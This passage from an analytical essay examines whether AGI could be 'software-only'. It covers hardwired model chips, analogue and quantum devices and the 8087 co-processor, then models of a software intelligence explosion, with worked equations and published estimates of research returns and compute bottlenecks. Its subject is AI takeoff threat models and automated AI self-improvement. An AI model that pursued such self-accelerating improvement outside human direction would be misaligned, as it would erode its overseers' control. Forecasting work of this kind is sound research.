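The case is harder if a company sells only chips and keeps the file secret. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes selling models as "neural cartridges", like the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s. It estimates that extracting a model's weights from such a chip would cost 25 times as much as extracting them from ordinary storage. Someone who bought a cartridge might therefore have an AGI but no practical way to copy it. Under the program reading, it would still be software-only, because the company has the file. Even if the company lost the file, a well-equipped laboratory might recover the weights from the chip. People have copied games from old cartridges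 to play on PCs, though reading billions of weights out of a modern chip would be much harder.

A hardwired AGI might also need more ordinary software than the HC1 does. On Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, an AGI has to keep learning new information, which it can't do by changing weights that a factory has fixed. heise online reports that users can adjust the HC1's model with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that work alongside the fixed ones. Suppose one block of fixed weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Instead of Wx, the chip calculates

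Wx + B(Ax)

where x is the input, A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers, and B has 4,096 rows of 16. The adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. If an AGI learned a new job this way, what it learned would be in rewritable memory, and its owner could copy it to another chip as a file. If it had to change most of its weights to learn the job, a hardwired chip would be the wrong place for it.

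Under the installed-hardware reading, a chip with a new AGI's weights built in does not qualify on the day the AGI appears, because nobody can make the chip before the weights exist. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that making a new chip for a different model takes about two months. A large model would take more work, because the HC1 holds 8 billion weights and a model the size of Ergo would need about 140 HC1s, each with different contents. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* reports that Taalas's planned HC2 is for models with about 20 billion weights. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 and plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs rather than to replace them.

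Under the fixed-compute definition, the answer can differ between the original model and later progress. Developers have to finish training a model before anyone can build it into a chip, so the chip can't be the reason for the model's abilities. If those abilities came from better software on existing computers, the advance was software-only. But making thousands of hardwired chips afterwards adds compute, and any further progress that depended on their speed would not be software-only.

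### Devices that are hard or impossible to copy

An analogue device can be copyable. Wright and colleagues propose building a trained model into a piece of glass. Regions of the glass about as wide as a wavelength of light would slow light by slightly different amounts, and these differences would act as the weights. Lasers would send the input through the glass as pulses, and detectors would measure what came out. Ordinary programmable hardware would handle the inputs and outputs, and might also correct for flaws in the glass.

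Wright and colleagues roughly calculate that a glass fibre 1 millimetre across and 1 metre long could hold a trillion weights and use about a ten-thousandth of the energy that GPUs use. Nobody has built one, and they warn that their estimates for the equipment around the glass could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If developers trained the model on ordinary computers and then made the glass to match, they would still have the file of weights. The table's "no" for the analogue device applies only if the device learned in a way that left no readable record.

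A much larger piece of glass would be a problem for the program sense of "software-only". Wright and colleagues think that 10^18 weights might be possible, about a million times as many as in today's largest models. At one byte per weight, the file would take up an exabyte, and copying it at a trillion bits a second would take about 90 days. A PC that had to read the whole file from a fast disk for each token would take about four and a half years per token, or roughly 600 years for a 100-word answer. The AGI would technically still count as software-only in the program sense, but the slowdown factor is much more informative than that classification.

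A file may not be enough to copy a system that uses a nanowire network. In a method called reservoir computing, researchers treat the network as a black box. For example, they might send in a picture as electrical signals and train a small, ordinary program to interpret the signals that come out. That program is easy to copy, but it was trained on one particular network. Another network's wires would have a different layout, so the same picture would produce different signals, and the program would probably misread them.

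Training a new device to imitate the old one would not change the "no" in the table, because the new device would still have to learn. The answer could change if someone invented an instrument that reads the network's state, which Rager and Webster do not claim is impossible. Current nanowire networks also have mainly short-term memory, so they are far from being able to hold an AGI's knowledge.

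The quantum co-processor gets "in principle only" because the memory needed to imitate it grows so quickly with the number of qubits. The most direct method stores one number for every possible combination of the qubits' 0s and 1s. At 16 bytes per number, 50 qubits take about 18 petabytes, or 18,000 one-terabyte drives. For 300 qubits, the method would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers know shortcuts for some quantum calculations, but if an AGI depended on one without a shortcut, no ordinary computer could have "enough memory". The AGI would then fail Chirimuuta's requirement that another material can do the job with resources people could realistically get.

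Even so, the developers could send the AGI's weights and instructions to another laboratory with a similar quantum chip. But they couldn't copy anything the AGI had learned and kept only in the qubits, because physics rules out copying unknown quantum states. This scenario is fairly remote, since today's frontier models don't use quantum computing and Byrnes thought a huge speedup from it very unlikely.

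### The 8087 and the "ordinary computer"

Under the installed-hardware reading, the same system can fail the test one year and pass it ten years later, because what people think of as an ordinary computer changes. Intel's 8087 maths co-processor, for example, started as an optional module and ended up inside nearly every PC. The table doesn't show this problem because it uses a single date.

Intel released the 8087 in 1980 to work alongside its 8086 and 8088 processors, which could do arithmetic directly only on whole numbers. The 8087 handled floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and very large or small quantities. According to *Die analysis of the 8087 math coprocessor's fast bit shifter* (2020), it did those calculations up to 100 times faster, which helped with spreadsheets, flight simulators and the drawing program AutoCAD, but it cost hundreds of dollars. The original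 IBM PC had a socket for the chip, and owners could choose whether to buy one.

Programs could also run without the 8087, because Intel released a software emulator with the chip, as OS/2 Museum's *Learn Something Old Every Day, Part XX* explains. A programmer used ordinary 8087 instructions, and the compiler marked each one as it translated the program. Another tool, the linker, could then leave the instructions alone or replace each with a call to the emulator, which did the same calculation on the main processor.

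Microsoft later improved on this by having programs with its emulator check for an 8087 when they started. If they found one, the emulator changed each call back into the real instruction the first time the program reached it. The same copy of a program could therefore run at practically full speed on a PC with the chip and more slowly on a PC without it.

In the early 1980s, the answers to the four questions were mixed. A spreadsheet program worked without the 8087 and could be copied as a file. But most computers didn't have the chip. It was also the only co-processor for 8086 and 8088 PCs, according to DOS Days' *math coprocessors*, so buyers couldn't use another maker's instead. By the time of the 386, they could choose from several co-processors.

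Intel then built the co-processor into the 486DX, which Molecular Expressions describes as basically a 386 and its 387 co-processor on one piece of silicon. The 486SX, a cheaper version, had no working co-processor, although O'Reilly's *Math Coprocessors (Floating-Point Units)* states that every Intel processor since the 486DX has included one. The "co-processor" that Intel sold for the 486SX was practically a complete 486DX, so it could do all the work of the chip it was meant to assist.

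An unchanged spreadsheet program that was too slow without an 8087 would have failed the installed-hardware test in 1980 and passed it by the late 1990s. This isn't a good reason to abandon the test, because its result is clear if it has a date. So is the statement "Most households can receive this broadcast," which became true of television without any change in the broadcasts. The program verdict stayed the same because the file always worked on a PC without the chip.

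A useful accelerator won't necessarily become standard the way the 8087's floating-point hardware did. Many newer PC processors include an NPU, and most include basic graphics circuits. But the fastest gaming cards are still separate, partly because they need their own fast memory and a lot of power. An RTX 5090 can draw up to 575 watts, far more than a thin laptop could supply or cool.

Chips with one model's weights built in are even less likely to become a standard part of processors, as the 8087's functions did. People still needed the arithmetic of a 1980 co-processor in 1990, but models go out of date much faster. When Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026, Meta had released the Llama 3.1 model built into it about a year and a half earlier, and it was already old by the standards of the field. If PC makers built a model into every processor, those chips would not help their customers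 run an AGI that came out two years later.

### Whether the cut-off is arbitrary

Someone could accept these verdicts and still object to dividing the cases into "yes" and "no", because any cutoff seems arbitrary. If a system still counts as useful when it runs 20 times slower without its card, it should presumably still count at 21 times slower, and repeating that step eventually leads to a system that runs a million times slower.

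There is no slowdown factor at which every system stops being useful, but people usually want an AGI for a particular job, and the job limits how slow it can be. Suppose an accounting firm has 50 desktop PCs without accelerator cards and wants to use an AGI with 40 billion weights. If checking a client's accounts takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, a PC needs about 75 minutes without a card and under four minutes with one. Each PC could check nine clients' accounts in a 12-hour night, so the firm wouldn't need to buy anything for that work. Even with a card, the AGI would be too slow to do that much reasoning while a client waited on the phone. The firm can work this out without deciding whether the AGI is "really" software-only.

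A graded answer also helps with questions other than how fast a model runs, such as how soon a dangerous fault in it can be fixed. If developers find one, people who run the model on GPUs can download a corrected version the same day. For a model on an FPGA, engineers might first have to spend hours generating a new configuration. For one built into a chip like the HC1, a small adapter might fix the fault, but otherwise the owner would have to wait about two months for a new chip. Someone choosing hardware for a hospital would want to know these times, which a single label doesn't include.

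Some of the differences are also so large that the exact cut-off hardly matters. Copying all of Ergo's weights from one fast disk to another takes a few minutes. If the same abilities existed only in an analogue device that nobody could read, making a second copy would require training another device, which could take months. These two systems fall in different categories whether or not a copy that takes an hour or a day counts as easy.

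A forecaster can avoid most of the argument by giving the four answers instead of the label. For the PC with the added card, the forecast might read, "It runs 20 to 100 times slower without the card, three companies make suitable cards, the weights are a file, and one home PC in ten has a card with enough memory." The "one in ten" is invented, but someone could check such a figure, and another forecaster who expected one in a hundred would know what they disagreed about.

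## Takeoff when the hardware is held fixed

The number of people who own a suitable card affects how widely an AGI could spread, but not how quickly its developers could improve it on the chips they already have. If AI systems did the improving, each better system could speed up the work on the next. If progress kept accelerating this way without added compute, the result would be a software-only singularity, or software intelligence explosion.

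### How AI could improve itself on the same chips

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson describe a loop with roughly these steps:

1. A company builds an AI that can do all the work of its human AI researchers.
2. It runs many copies of that AI on the chips it already has.
3. The copies find better algorithms, better training data and better ways to use a trained model.
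4. With these improvements, the same chips can run more copies, or faster or more capable ones.
5. The stronger workforce repeats step 3.

Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model could then run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second. But the first AI to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

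AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips or helping to make more of them. But Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons to look at software first. Developers will probably automate the software feedback loop before the others, and it has the shortest delays.

The models of this loop use "software" in Forethought's broad sense, which covers every source of progress except added compute. In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI. An improvement that makes each copy smarter or faster also counts as a doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. That conversion involves a lot of guesswork, since nobody knows how many average researchers are worth one excellent one.

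### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles

Adding AI researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson give the example of chips that can run one AGI, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the AGI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AGIs.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The next doubling takes 6 papers, which two AGIs write in 3 months. The one after that takes 18, which four AGIs write in 4.5 months. The number of AGIs keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer.

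If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two AGIs write the next 3 papers in 1.5 months, and four AGIs write the 4.5 after that in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the total time approaches 8 months but never reaches it. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the software would be infinitely good after 8 months. That is impossible, so the pattern would have to break down before then.

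Progress switches from speeding up to slowing down when each doubling of software starts to take more than twice as many papers as the last. Researchers express this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and continues at a steady exponential rate if r is 1. In the paper-writing example, r is about 0.6 in the case that slows down and about 1.7 in the case that speeds up.

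### Two cases worked through

Economists use a slightly more detailed version:

growth rate of software = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, R is the research input, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research input and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

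Once AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so each time software doubles,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β−λ)

In this version, r = λ/β. If β is 0.5 and r is 1.2, then λ is 0.6 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If r is instead 0.7, then λ is 0.35 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long. Both cases in the table start with an assumed first doubling of 30 days.

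| Doubling | Days it takes if r = 1.2 | Days it takes if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 |
| 5th | 23 | 45 |
| 10th | 16 | 76 |
| 20th | 8 | 216 |

After a year, software would have doubled about 24 times in the faster case and 8 times in the slower one. Eight doublings are a 256-fold improvement, so even an explosion that eventually fizzles could change a great deal first.

Eth and Davidson make the same point with a steeper slowdown. They also use an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, but they leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. They compare this very roughly to the yearly growth of frontier AI at the time from software and hardware together. r determines whether progress speeds up, but calculating how sharply also requires λ or β.

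### Estimates of r

AI hasn't taken over all AI research, so nobody can observe r for the loop itself. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. If the number of researchers doubles over some period and the software doubles 1.4 times, r is about 1.4.

Epoch AI got that figure for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's central estimates for four other areas: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of limits), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Their own rough calculation for algorithms in general divides the 28% annual growth in typical efficiency on large problems by the roughly 7% annual growth in the programming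 workforce, which gives 4.

They consider 1 to 4 a reasonable range for AI software today. But all the measurements come from years in which computers were also getting faster, so faster hardware may explain part of the results. For fixed hardware, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

Davidson and Houlden reach their median estimate through a chain of adjustments to the image-recognition figure:

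| Step | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start with the efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Add the gains in ability that more efficient training allows | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, scaffolding and better prompts | 4 |
| Allow for compute for experiments no longer growing | 3 |
| Allow for researchers no longer getting larger machines to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Allow for good ideas running out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

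Several of these steps could change the conclusion on their own. If better training efficiency only increased the number of copies, without making each copy more capable, the same steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r starts above 1.

### From r to years of progress

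A forecaster also needs to know how fast research would be progressing when the loop starts and how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation many times with different values for these quantities. Each run starts when a company replaces each human AI researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

They expect this to make research much less than 900 times faster, because thirty times as many researchers would duplicate a lot of work and have to share the same chips for experiments. A simple calculation gives a speed-up of 2.8 from the extra researchers and 5.5 from the extra speed, which multiply to about 15. After comparing this with surveys of AI researchers and other estimates, they chose a range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8.

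They guess that training could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. Part of their argument is that people learn with far less computation than AI does, and that human learning isn't close to ideal either. For example, human experts spend only a small part of their lives studying their subject. They call this estimate of the limits their most uncertain input.

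The simulation gives these chances:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A "year's worth" of progress here means what AI recently gained in a year from better software and added compute together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that gain to each, so getting three years' worth of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software advances. For scale, the models GPT-3.5 and o3 were three years apart.

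The 60% in this table depends less on an explosion than it appears to. At a steady eight times the old speed, the six years of software progress needed for the three-year result would take nine months, even without further acceleration. With all the median values, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates. The three-year result therefore depends mostly on the size of the initial speed-up and on progress not slowing much soon afterwards. Ten years' worth in one year is harder to reach, because it would take two and a half years at eight times the old speed. It would require a larger initial speed-up, a strong acceleration, or both.

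### Greenblatt's even odds

Greenblatt puts the chance of a fairly long software-only singularity at roughly 50%, counting only cases where software adds more than a 500-fold gain in effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) beyond the existing trend. That gain is equivalent to about five years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

He started from an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute language models need for a given level of performance by a factor of 3 to 4 each year. Over the same period, the amount of hardware AI companies used grew about 4-fold each year, and their research labour, adjusted for quality, roughly doubled each year. He counted the doubled labour as a 1.6-fold increase to account for duplicated work.

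The next step was to divide the credit between labour and hardware. Greenblatt guessed that AI researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies that research input is proportional to compute^0.4 × labour^0.6. His first calculation from these figures contained an error, and he accepted a reader's correction. The corrected version divides the growth of software by the growth of research input, then multiplies by 0.6, because only labour would grow if compute were fixed:

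ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) × 0.6 ≈ 0.9

That is just below the threshold of 1. If software progress was 4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the result is 0.99.

The result depends even more on the guess about working with less compute. According to Davidson and Houlden, researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast thought that having a tenth of the compute would make their progress 40% slower, which is a slowdown by a factor of about 1.7 rather than 2.5. In the same formula, that raises the result from 0.9 to about 1.4. Even odds are therefore a sensible reading of this calculation. Greenblatt later raised his estimate to perhaps 60%, partly because better algorithms also make AI researchers more capable, which his first estimate had underweighted.

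### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

The strongest reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need to run experiments. A million automated researchers with good ideas might spend most of their time waiting for chips to test them on.

Whether that happens depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu measure this with σ, the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants the most research for its money raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. A high σ means that it can easily use one instead of the other. They combine research compute K and labour L into a single research input, F:

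F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ measures the importance of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form that Greenblatt used. The table shows how research input changes as labour grows, with compute held fixed and γ set to 0.5.

| Increase in labour | Research input if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
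| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | About 270 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 times | 1,000 times | About 250,000 times |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could only double the research input. The conditions for an explosion therefore depend on σ. In terms of λ and β, they are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | r, defined as λ/β, has to be above 1 |
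| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β | r has to be above 1 even after multiplying by labour's share |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas have to get easier to find as software improves |

If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find at a sufficient rate. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1 and include labour's share in their r. If σ is below 1, their simulation will eventually be too optimistic, but that point could be a long way off because the ceiling on research input also depends on γ. With σ at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, research input could grow almost tenfold before a lack of compute stopped it.

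### Two estimates of σ that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for years between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year, with figures for staff, wages, compute and the cost of renting chips. They then examined how the companies changed their mix of compute and people as the cost of renting chips changed relative to wages.

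The first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted their spending heavily towards it, as one would expect if compute and labour were good substitutes.

For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, and got a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace compute at all. Frontier models had grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If people could have replaced those experiments, we would expect the companies to have hired more people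 instead.

Whether to count raw compute or the number of experiments on near-frontier models depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. A test on a model the size of GPT-2 costs far less than it used to, so raw compute is the right measure if such tests are as useful as ever. The number of near-frontier experiments matters more if an idea has to work on a model close to the frontier before anyone can trust it.

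The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no research compute figures for most companies, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this effectively treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of its research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, which describes the earlier findings on σ as inconclusive.

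Even if large experiments matter most, AIs doing research might need fewer of them. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could also check each experiment for bugs before running it, stop it once the answer was clear, and work more on prompts and scaffolding, which take little compute to test. If they learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that AI is no better at this than people are.

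Greenblatt considers a company that uses 20% of its compute to run copies of an AI researcher, which leaves each copy only four times as much compute for experiments as it uses for its own thinking. Better algorithms would let the company run more copies, so each copy's share would shrink. The compute needed to run or briefly train an existing model would fall at about the same rate, so each copy could do as many of those experiments as before. The compute needed to train a model from scratch would probably fall more slowly, and the researchers would have to do this training on smaller and smaller models relative to the frontier. Greenblatt considers this problem somewhat important but not fatal to the idea.

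### Whether past software gains needed growing computers

AI companies have never had to work for years with a fixed amount of compute, so the best evidence of what would happen is how past algorithmic improvements depended on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Gundlach and colleagues of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In that analysis, algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8 times for small models and almost 100 times for frontier models.

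Some improvements therefore seem to help mainly on large computers. If compute had stopped growing years ago, developers would have gained much less from them and might not have noticed some of them. A forecaster who assumes the frontier rate would continue on fixed hardware could be crediting software with gains that needed more chips.

Image recognition provides similar evidence. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months when performance was held fixed. Because of this difference, Davidson and Houlden reduce their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7.

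This is good evidence that software progress would slow, but not that it would stop. Small models also improved, and a software intelligence explosion would begin with data centres far larger than any researchers had during most of the period studied. Developers might not yet have found many of the algorithms that suit data centres of that size. Eth and Davidson treat the question as open and suggest studying whether growing hardware made particular advances, such as the transformer, possible.

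### How long each round takes

The equations so far model progress as continuous, as if each idea immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice, developers must first test the idea and often train a new model. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go around the loop once. He argues that growth can't approach infinity as a fixed date nears unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

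Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose each round takes three months and makes software 2 times better, then 4 times, then 8 times, then 16 times. After one year, software is 1,024 times as good. If the pattern continues, it becomes about 67 million times better again in the second year, but the total improvement by any given date is still finite.

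The main training run alone can take several months for the most powerful models. In the worked case with an r of 1.2, the 20th doubling takes 8 days, so a company that had to train a new model for every doubling could not keep to that schedule. Eth and Davidson reply that training could get shorter. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers could use a factor of 3 to finish in about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. They could also improve the existing model's scaffolding or fine-tune it instead of training a new one.

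Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which AI developers use part of their software gains to train faster, and the overall conclusion stayed the same. Ord's point therefore counts strongly against an explosion that reaches extreme levels within days, but much less against three years of progress in one year, because a year leaves time for several training runs.

### How strong the loop is now

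AI already helps with the research that improves AI, so researchers can try to measure this feedback loop before it is complete. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers, more compute or other outside help. They break the loop into three links: how much extra research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI's abilities, and how much better AI increases research. Each link is the percentage change in its output divided by the percentage change in its input, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three ratios is greater than 1.

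They measure AI's abilities with Epoch AI's capability index. With the data available, they calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. At that rate, a 10-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the 15% threshold.

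By this estimate, the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and they think the gain per point has been rising, so the gain could cross the threshold soon. The figure for engineers might also be too high for research as a whole. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises Ord's argument that coding may not be holding AI research back, since researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and recognise the important conceptual problems.

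The loop could also become self-sustaining for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times more efficient, the total compute falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, such as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

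An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at, say, running a business, for which useful training data may be harder to get. The software would then improve explosively by AI researchers' measures, while the effects on the rest of the economy lagged far behind.

### More copies or more capable ones

All the models that use a single r treat a large number of weak AI researchers as equivalent to a smaller number of strong ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

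His model separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion, and neither can make up for the other.

Suppose AI can do half of the research tasks instantly, but people still have to do the other half. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well progress on some tasks can replace progress on others, research could reach about six times its human-only level and would then stop speeding up. Suppose instead that AI can do nearly every task but never becomes more efficient. The fixed stock of chips then supports the same amount of AI labour as before, spread over more tasks, and that labour can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

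Tadepalli estimates a separate r for each kind of improvement. For efficiency, he divides the logarithm of its yearly growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people, so if people still did 20% of the work, one more doubling would leave them with 8%. After removing the part of the trend that came from added compute, he gets an r of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

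Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency only slightly. When Tadepalli varied all his inputs at random within plausible ranges, 49% of the combinations produced an explosion. He stresses that this is not a 49% probability, since it depends on how he chose the ranges. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations is more reliable. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

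His model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models, so the objection about bottlenecks applies fully to his results. If experiments near the frontier are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, fewer than 49% of the combinations should lead to an explosion.

AI companies could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing figures they already have. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these.

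## What a needed add-on module would change about takeoff and control

A company can keep improving its AI without new hardware only if it already has the hardware the AI needs. If an AGI needs an add-on module to run at a useful speed, the effect on takeoff depends on how many of those modules exist when the AGI appears. The module might be common, like the gaming GPUs already in millions of computers. It might be scarce, like a new type of chip that one start-up sells by the hundred. Or nobody might have invented it yet, in which case the AGI could work but take a year to do what a person does in an hour.

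If the AGI needed a module that was already common, the requirement would delay almost nothing. If the module were scarce, fewer people could use the AGI at first, though its developers might own enough modules to continue their research. If the module had not been invented yet, the developers would have to wait too. They would need chip designers and a factory, and the people doing that work would then know that something was coming.

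### Three feedback loops

Besides the software loop, Forethought describes two others through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of chip-industry companies such as Nvidia, ASML and TSMC, which leads to better chips from the same number of factories. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by doing all the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

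| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to make a large stock of new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

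Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. It gives the slower loops better odds because their returns look stronger. In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research came with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many new robots and factories, unless raw materials run short.

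If the module is common, the software loop can start as soon as AI can do the research. If it is scarce, the loop can start then too, but only on the modules that the developers own. If it hasn't been invented, somebody has to go through the chip technology loop at least once first, and the AGI could give little help. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs, each running one copy of the AGI 10,000 times more slowly than the module would. Together, the copies do as much work as ten full-speed copies, but each needs more than a year for a task that would take an hour with the module. People and weaker AI systems would therefore have to design most of the module.

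### What a tenfold gain in compute does

Suppose the modules arrive and let the company do *m* times as much AI research as before. In the growth equation for software, the pace of progress is proportional to research input raised to the power λ, which measures how much extra research speeds things up. Multiplying the input by m therefore gives

new pace = m^λ × old pace

If m is 10 and λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 3.2 times as fast, so a doubling of software that would have taken 30 days takes 9.5 days.

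The gain doesn't affect whether progress then accelerates, because the modules multiply the pace before and after each doubling by the same factor of 3.2, so the ratio of one doubling time to the next is unchanged. Acceleration depends on whether λ is larger than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

For example, if β is 0.6, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. With the modules, the first doubling takes 9.5 days and the 18th takes 31, about as long as the first would have taken without them. Before the 18th doubling begins, software would have improved about 130,000-fold in ten months, instead of the two years and seven months this would take without the modules. A single batch of better chips could thus make takeoff much faster even if progress slowed throughout.

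This calculation assumes that the modules help with experiments as much as with thinking. A GPU can help with both, but a chip with one model's weights built in can only run more copies of an AI researcher, not train the new models those researchers want to test. If compute for experiments is hard to replace (an elasticity σ of 0.5, with equal weights on compute and labour), ten times as many AI researchers would raise research input only 1.8-fold. With λ at 0.5, progress would speed up by about 35% instead of 220%.

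### Better chips again and again

The condition for acceleration changes if AI keeps redesigning the modules. Suppose that every time software doubles, the hardware's total computing power goes through *h* doublings of its own. Research input then grows by a factor of 2^(1+h) instead of 2, and

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λ(1+h))

With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.6, as before, progress speeds up if h is above 0.2, which means more than one doubling of hardware for every five of software. A second loop could therefore keep software progress accelerating when the software loop alone would not. Forethought's estimates follow the same pattern. It gives about a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together would accelerate, and about 90% for all three loops.

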